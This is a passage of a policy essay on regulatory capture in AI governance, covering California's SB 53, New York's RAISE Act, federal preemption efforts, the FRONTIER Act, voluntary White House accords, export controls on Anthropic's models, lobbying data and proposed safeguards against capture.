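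Their example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An agency with its own statute would have to follow a public procedure and give reasons that a court could review. Companies could still lobby it, but outsiders would have a record to examine.

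A regulator needs the power to impose penalties as much as it needs expertise. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. Embedded supervisors can also be captured. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched, and one person interviewed said that capture set in within weeks.

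Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given AI evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. A public agency could demand access and compare the two documents, but only if its staff understood the systems and did not plan to work for the company.

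An expert agency can be captured too, as the Interstate Commerce Commission was. Congress could reduce this risk by letting an AI agency judge only whether a model is safe, not whether the public needs another developer, and by giving existing developers no right to object to a newcomer. Teachout proposes spreading enforcement among state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers, so that a company that captures the federal regulator would still face the others. Her system would give companies less certainty, and lawsuits usually come only after the harm.

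Some writers fear that government regulation would make AI more dangerous. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) doubts that politicians will look beyond their own borders and terms of office. In the discussion that followed, he argued that companies have better reasons to think ahead, just as a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil because a buyer will pay less for ruined land. But the argument fails for a catastrophe that destroys the company along with everybody else, because the owners can lose only their investment, however large the harm to others.

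Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised two other dangers in that discussion. Governments might be worse than companies at making AI systems follow human intentions, and strong controls might help a totalitarian state emerge. Matthew Barnett added that if advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would cause deaths. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he argued that a one-year pause would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. This figure assumes that AI would otherwise prevent all those deaths immediately, so the number of deaths caused by waiting is probably much lower.

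Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that regulation often goes wrong but that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be more dangerous. He also worried that complicated testing rules would restrain everyone except the large companies that most needed to slow down. He preferred that developers at least report publicly what their internal systems can do, and he thought a general pause would be harder to capture than a more nuanced scheme. Under Amodei's principles, an agency would decide which models are "significantly" more capable, which exceptions to allow and how long each company must wait, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over every decision.

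## Federal limits on state AI laws, and voluntary agreements

Congress has created none of the regulators that AI companies have proposed. Since 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have focused mostly on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal law can replace a state's rule with a national one or remove it without replacing it. A company that wanted weaker regulation would gain most from removal, because a single act would free it from every state's requirements.

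### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. It had no exemption for laws on critical risks and created no federal safety duty to replace them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at the time, and if the House bill had become law, California and New York could have passed them but not enforced them.

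In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the freeze to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, children's advocates, musicians and state officials all campaigned against the freeze, because it threatened state laws on child safety and on imitating singers' voices as well as laws on catastrophes.

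In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI bills if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly that a ten-year freeze on state laws was too blunt. OpenAI's request is consistent with an attempt to capture regulation by weakening it, but it doesn't show that the company asked for the freeze, which didn't require companies to give the government anything in return.

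House Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. That failed too, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It did not exempt critical-risk laws.

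Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that an executive order alone cannot block state laws (Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and no federal statute covers the safety of frontier models. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

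The administration can still put pressure on states. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026), and Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on its validity. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

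Besides Colorado's law, which was a sectoral protection, the White House opposed a critical-risk bill in Utah. HB 286, written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as California and would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The letter is good evidence of federal pressure, but it is evidence of capture only if a company asked for it, and nobody has shown that one did. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

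In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) lists the state powers that the White House proposed to keep: general laws that protect children and consumers, zoning, and rules for a state's own use of AI. The list does not include critical-risk laws. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

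### Bills that would replace state duties with federal ones

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop models, but would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that objected to the freeze (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

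The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents.
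- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed verification body, which judges whether the benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk.

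The bill is stricter than any state law in several ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague one. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which California and New York don't require. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would have to publish a framework and pay for an audit, whereas in California it has only the basic duties. Breaking these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model up to $10 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

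Other clauses favour the companies. Developers would still choose their own auditors. The department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if training became cheaper and smaller models became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

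As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. Connecticut's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because it falls outside those three subjects.

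The bill would displace the states' critical-risk laws but leave most sectoral protections alone. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. This makes the bill easier to pass than the 2025 moratorium, because many of the groups that defeated the moratorium have less to lose, and few organised groups defend critical-risk laws.

The bill also sets no delay for preemption, but it would give developers up to a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. If Congress enacted this text in March 2027, California might immediately lose the power to enforce its framework rules, while the federal ones would not apply until March 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

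Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected in June that the earlier draft turned a floor into a ceiling (Roll Call (2026)). A federal ten-day deadline for incident reports, for example, would override New York's 72-hour deadline if it were a ceiling. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, and California's developers would have to report within ten days instead of fifteen.

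On 19 November Trahan announced that she would change the bill to a floor, which would allow state laws that are "more protective". According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which could be difficult if a state law has a shorter deadline but a smaller fine than the federal one.

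| Attempt | Effect on critical-risk laws | Federal duty in their place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | None | Defeated |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | No exemption, but the order cannot void them | None | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No exemption listed | None specified | A proposal to Congress |
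| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Replaced for three years | Frameworks and audits | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Replaced | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Under revision |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive | The same, plus rules on self-improvement | Summary published |

Three other bipartisan bills would impose binding duties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue developers over defective AI products. Chuck Grassley's bill would protect employees who report AI dangers. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

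Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

### One national standard or several state laws

Supporters of a single standard say states create too many different rules. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which he assumed preemption would cause.

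Most of those bills have nothing to do with critical risk. The three main state laws on frontier models share most of their definitions, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will usually satisfy both New York and California. The burden would grow if many more states passed their own laws, and the patchwork could become a barrier for smaller frontier developers. If each of the fifty states required separate paperwork costing $200,000 a year, a developer would spend $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

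State AI laws also raise a question of fairness. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a California rule affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it. The Supreme Court has accepted some effects of this kind. In 2023 it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines. This is their strongest argument, since states cannot see classified intelligence about cyberattacks or negotiate with China. It supports a federal law, but a federal floor, which states could exceed, would serve national security as well as a ceiling would, unless a state rule exposed secrets or interfered with federal work.

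States can try different rules and learn from the results. Illinois will test whether outside audits work, and New York will test whether a specialised office can keep its rules up to date. Several regulators are also harder to capture than one. If companies had a 50% chance of weakening each of three state laws, and the outcomes were independent, they would have a 12.5% chance of weakening all three. The real chance is higher, because the same companies lobby in every state and New York copied some of the concessions California made. But one strict state can protect people elsewhere if developers follow its rules nationwide.

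Incumbents can also capture state regulation and use it to keep out competitors. After Congress loosened federal control of trucking in 1980, many states kept restricting competition within their borders. Congress ended most of those controls in 1994 by preempting state rules on truckers' rates, routes and services. This preemption helped customers and newcomers by removing rules that protected incumbents.

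### What lobbying disclosures show

Companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Their reports to Congress give approximately these totals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3 million |
| Meta | $19 million | $24 million | $26 million |

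OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their lobbying spending more than tenfold in two years, which shows that federal policy had become much more important to them. Meta spent far more, but it also lobbied on privacy, children's use of social media and many other subjects. The reports list the bills and issues lobbyists discussed, but not how much was spent on each.

The reports also don't show which side a company took. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about the same amount in 2025, though OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws and Anthropic opposed the moratorium. By May 2026, policy analysts said large technology firms were increasingly pressing Congress for preemption (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)), but the totals cannot confirm this.

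Much of the effort to influence policy does not appear under a company's name. Trade associations file their own reports, and campaign donations don't legally count as lobbying. By March 2026, Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, had raised far more than OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbying in all three years.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

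The federal government has no binding safety rules for frontier models, but it has two voluntary arrangements. Trump created the first with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that agencies must design a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine those models for 30 days before a wider release.

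A developer that refuses breaks no law. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened this in a documented concession to the industry's concerns. The change could matter a great deal, because if a proper test of a model's hacking ability takes 45 days, the developer can release the model before the government has finished. A shorter wait may also persuade more companies to take part.

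The other arrangement dates from 29 September 2026. News reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, apparently two names for the same two-page document. It was signed by Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

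According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do, and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

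The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and accepted that Congress might later turn these steps into law.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Illinois will also let developers choose their auditors, but a developer that skips the audit can owe $1 million, and the public will be able to read a redacted report.

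The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise. The FTC can treat a false promise to customers as deception. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and a promise of "robust" controls is hard to prove false.

The voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023 give some idea of what to expect from such agreements. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, so the scores show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a commitment had been kept, but don't prove that any were broken.

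### Export controls and the power to reward or punish

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without an AI statute. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they used export controls to order the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everybody. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Four days later the government lifted the restrictions, except those on foreign organisations' use of Mythos.

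Nobody outside the government could check whether it would have treated another company the same way, though the danger may have been real and a regulator needs to be able to act quickly. Slaughter and May report that Amazon had raised concerns about Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops competing models. A public procedure would have shown how much weight officials gave Amazon's warning.

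According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The institute warns that such wide discretion invites cronyism. Courts offer limited help because federal law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution.

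Here officials hold the threat and companies have a reason to pay for protection from it, whereas in capture a company bends the government's policy. The legal scholar Fred McChesney called this use of threats "rent extraction" in 1987. If a model earns $30 million a day, an 18-day suspension costs its developer $540 million. A developer that sees a 10% chance of such an order next year could justify spending up to $54 million on lobbyists, donations or public praise of the president to remove the risk. That spending would not improve safety, and a developer might also keep quiet about a federal policy that it thinks is dangerous.

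Officials can also use their discretion to reward companies. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had built a close relationship with Trump. Other executives now have a reason to seek a similar relationship, although the timing does not prove that Huang's relationship with Trump secured the licences.

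The FRONTIER Act would limit this power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. The department would have to publish its final orders, with some redactions, and the developer could ask for a hearing and later go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk. These limits would cover only actions that officials take substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited espionage or foreign access instead might still be able to use export controls.

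## What the cases share, and which safeguards against capture have evidence

The table compares the trucking case with the eight AI cases. The columns on who gains and who pays cover only the disputed part of each law or proposal. The last column grades the public evidence under the three-part test: a stated public interest, a shift away from that interest, and action and intent by the group that gains.

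| Case | Harm targeted | Who is bound | Who gains | Who pays | Direction | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trucking, 1935–1980 | Unstable and unsafe transport | Carriers of most goods | Certificate holders, union drivers | Shippers, newcomers | Exclusion | Strong |
| California's SB 53 | Critical risks | Frontier developers | Large developers | The public, which learns less | Weakening | Good, for weak capture |
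| New York's RAISE Act | Critical risks | Frontier developers | Large developers | The public | Weakening | Plausible, not established |
| Audit laws in Illinois and California | Critical risks, breaches of AI law | Large developers, auditors | Audited companies, accountants | The public, specialist auditors | Mostly weakening | Limited |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, harmful uses | Model developers, sellers and users of listed systems | Companies with lighter or later duties | Job applicants, borrowers, the public | Weakening | Plausible for the Code, unsettled for the delay |
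| Colorado's two acts | Discrimination by software | Makers and users of decision software | Large companies, exempt health-care bodies | People whom the software assesses | Mostly weakening | Moderate, for weak capture |
| Licensed professions and drivers | Bad advice, crashes | AI companies | Professionals, drivers | Patients, passengers | Exclusion | Suggestive in Illinois, unproven elsewhere |
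| Proposals for a federal regulator | Critical risks | Frontier developers | Leading developers | Challengers or the public | Either | An attempt at most |
| Federal limits on state laws | Depends on the state law | States | AI companies | People whom state laws protect | Weakening | Lobbying documented, its effect unproven |

### Companies weaken, workers exclude

The direction of capture mostly follows Olson's logic. AI companies usually tried to lighten the laws that would bind them, while the clearest efforts to keep AI out came from people whose work it could replace. Ball expected this second kind of pressure, warning that schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies would also try to influence a central regulator to protect their incomes.

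One exception is the EU, which delayed its rules for ordinary businesses but not those for a handful of rich developers. Other cases combine looser rules with provisions that could put some competitors at a disadvantage. Colorado's rewrite removed duties from nearly everyone, but its health-care exemption does not cover clinics based in other states. Anthropic's draft bill would have weakened state laws, while its founder's proposed security rules could exclude open models.

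Only trucking clearly meets the whole test for strong capture, and California is the best-documented AI case. Both findings partly reflect which records are available. Economists had 45 years of trucking data and a market price for the certificates, and California's trade associations put their requests in a letter. New York's governor and legislators negotiated in private, so the weaker evidence there doesn't mean companies had less influence.

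The test also misses some influence. It is meant to detect a shift in policy, usually by comparing an early draft with the final text. That comparison cannot show whether a company persuaded legislators to leave something out before anyone wrote a draft.

### What 17 experts feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts who see the policy process from inside. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers asked them which outcomes would count as capture and which channels of influence mattered most.

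Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had little to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now outdated, because AI companies have since found many paying customers.

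The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
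| Status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance by sponsoring it | 7 |

Several experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for law. That happened to some extent in California, where SB 53 made large developers publish and follow the kind of framework that leading developers already had. A company's own practice can be a sensible starting point, and Wei and colleagues say such agenda-setting isn't always harmful. But it makes legislators less likely to require something the companies have never done.

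Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 different goals, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. This makes the first part of the capture test hard to apply, because two people who want different things from a law will disagree about whether an amendment damaged it.

The study identifies channels better than it measures their effects. The researchers chose the experts partly through personal referrals, and 17 interviews cannot represent everyone in the field. They also asked only about influence by companies, so the study cannot show whether professions or unions were a greater danger. The interviews took place before any American state law on frontier models took effect.

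### What news reports and public comments reveal

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news articles instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, retaliation and the hiring of former officials. The researchers then searched 100 articles for these mechanisms. Of these, 75 were Reuters stories published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits, and the other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

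They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Most of the common mechanisms involved shaping public debate or breaking and stretching existing law on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The most frequent arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16% of the articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

The researchers acknowledge that these counts do not measure how much capture occurs. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had collected, which were about capture to begin with, but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. The categories also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements.

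Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fail the three-part test. For example, a government might repeat an industry's arguments because it agrees with them, and a company complaining that rules are unfair may be right. The list is a useful guide for investigators, but each instance would need more evidence to count as capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower channel, the written comments that anyone can send when an American federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. If Wagner's theory of information capture applies, companies might use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

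Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests companies leave some of the formal argument to their associations.

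More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all such citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the theory of information capture. This is a fair reading of the citations, but they are an imperfect measure of the burden on officials. The study left out reports attached to comments, and a company can submit complicated technical claims without citing anything. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group. Most importantly, the study doesn't show which comments changed a rule, and it couldn't include private meetings.

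Research on how much commenters influence other federal rules has mixed results. Some studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that agencies respond more to businesses than to other commenters. But in 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment only to show a court that they considered it.

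### Safety work as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can also influence law through the technology they build, including privacy tools, bias controls, safety tests and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended). One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. A company that uses it might argue that it never collects personal data, so a privacy rule should not apply.

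A company could be excused from a whole rule because it uses a technique that solves only part of the problem. A model trained this way can still reveal something about the people whose data it learned from. Similarly, a company could cite its own safety tests as a reason not to let a regulator run any.

The usual accusation against AI companies, made by critics such as David Sacks, is that they use talk of safety to obtain heavy rules. Yew and Judge instead describe companies using safety work to avoid such rules. Their argument concerns the legal function of these techniques and does not show how often companies avoid rules this way. Some of the techniques also make people safer, and a law that gave no credit for them would discourage their use. Legislators can ask what harm remains after a company has applied a technique, and keep the duties that address that harm.

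### Doubts about the remedies

Proposals for preventing capture are much more common than tests of them. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argued in a 2025 article in *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture and that existing remedies are insufficient or underdeveloped. Wei and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary.

Metcalf's doubts are reasonable for AI, because hardly any AI law is old enough to have tested a safeguard. Older industries provide better evidence. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning and paying auditors independently of the companies they check. The safeguards below have less rigorous support, and some help against one direction of capture while making the other easier.

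### Deciding what and whom a law covers

A narrow definition of harm reduces the number of groups with a reason to lobby. Colorado's first act covered eight fields, from hiring to legal services, and gave special treatment to insurers, banks, health-care bodies and small employers. SB 53 covers a few very large harms and exempts no industry. This comparison supports narrow definitions only weakly, because the two laws differ in many other ways.

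Capture can also happen through narrowing a law's definitions, as when California's legislators required companies to report stolen model weights only if the theft hurt someone. A good definition therefore covers only certain kinds of disaster but includes a wide range of warning signs that companies must report.

A law can also bind too few companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model with two companies, one that builds a general-purpose system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety minimum that binds only the second company can make the final product less safe than having no rule would.

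Suppose that without a rule, the developer brings safety to level 5 and the specialist raises it to 8. If the law then requires the specialist to reach level 6, the developer may stop at 2, knowing that the specialist must do the rest, and the specialist may stop at 6 because further improvement now costs too much. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem. The result depends on the model's assumptions and nobody has tested it on actual AI companies, but it is a reason for caution when developers ask legislators to regulate only the uses of their AI models.

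Size thresholds protect small companies from fixed compliance costs. The concentration among web vendors after Europe's data-protection law suggests that markets can become more concentrated without such thresholds. The usual weakness of thresholds is that companies stay just below them. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49 employees or slightly fewer.

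AI developers have less reason to stay below a threshold. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, a developer would hardly turn down $20 million in sales to keep its revenue below $500 million. The greater danger is that well-funded laboratories with little revenue would escape the full duties. A spending test like the FRONTIER Act's would help close that gap.

### Letting any safe competitor in

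Open standards address exclusion more directly because they let anyone sell a product that is safe enough. Trucking is good evidence for this, since easier entry brought in many new carriers while the government could still keep its safety rules.

Generic medicines are another example. Until 1984, companies that wanted to sell a copy of an existing American drug often had to repeat expensive clinical trials. Congress then let them show only that their copy delivered the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. The share of prescriptions filled with generic drugs rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996. Insurers and state laws also encouraged people to switch, so the new standard doesn't explain the whole increase.

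Incumbents can still obstruct an open standard if the procedure lets them object. Brand-name drug companies filed petitions that could delay a generic competitor by raising questions about its safety or equivalence. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti examined such petitions from 2011 to 2015 and found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected 92% of them. An AI regulator could accept safety evidence from competitors and keep processing the newcomer's application, so that an objection alone would not delay the application.

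### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It is most useful against exclusion, because the group that profits from the rule must win a new vote to keep it. In 1978 Congress set a date for closing the board that controlled American airlines' routes and fares, and the board closed on schedule.

The record in occupational licensing is less encouraging. Many states have reviewed their licences under sunset laws, but Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Members of a licensed occupation attend the review and have a lot to lose, while few of their customers know it is happening.

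A sunset clause can help companies that want to weaken a critical-risk law, because the law expires unless legislators renew it, and the companies don't have to persuade them to repeal it. A federal programme that required security measures at chemical plants with dangerous materials expired this way in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

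A review clause that leaves the law in force is safer. But a review has little effect if nobody has to act on it, as with the yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. Agencies that can change their own rules may still avoid doing so. Dickinson describes how procedural requirements and the risk of lawsuits have slowed American rulemaking so much that agencies often leave old rules alone or issue informal guidance instead. Every safeguard that adds a hearing or report makes this problem a little worse.

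### Publishing contacts and drafts

If officials publish records of their meetings, the requests they receive and each draft of a rule, outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what they got. This makes the third part of the capture test much easier to apply, as the public record did in California.

Detecting influence doesn't necessarily reduce it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues noted that companies accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023. Registering the meetings didn't correct this imbalance. Another expert thought disclosing meetings would help only slightly, and most of those interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Companies can also move conversations to settings the rules don't cover, such as the private dinners one expert described.

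Some reformers want to restrict contact between government and industry as well as disclose it. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules on these meetings, based partly on efforts to control the tobacco industry. An international treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from that industry's interests, and its guidelines advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary. This approach is harder to apply to AI because only the developer can give a regulator access to an unreleased model, whereas health officials can learn about the harm from cigarettes without the manufacturers.

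### Paying someone to represent the public

A public advocate is an official whose job is to represent people too numerous to organise. The state pays the advocate to read draft rules, so no individual has to give up an evening to do it. This addresses Olson's free-rider problem.

Many American states have such advocates in hearings on electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied almost three decades of these hearings and found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower profits where a consumer advocate took part. States did not create their advocates at random, so other differences between states may explain some of the result. The study is still among the better evidence for any safeguard against capture, because it is based on regulators' actual decisions.

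An AI advocate would have a harder task than an advocate for electricity customers. Those customers mostly want lower bills, and their advocate can calculate the savings. The public has conflicting interests in AI, since the same person may want a cheap medical chatbot and strict controls on models that could help make a weapon. An AI advocate would therefore need a clear instruction from the legislature, such as to argue for the law's stated purpose, as well as secure funding. A legislature that funds the office every year can cut its budget for annoying an industry. A levy on large developers would be steadier if the companies couldn't influence how the office spent it.

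### Technical staff in government

A regulator with its own engineers can check a company's claims and notice what the company has left out. Wei and colleagues consider government expertise one of the most urgent needs, and few people disagree. However, most of the support for this safeguard comes from expert opinion and reasoning, not from studies that compare captured and uncaptured agencies.

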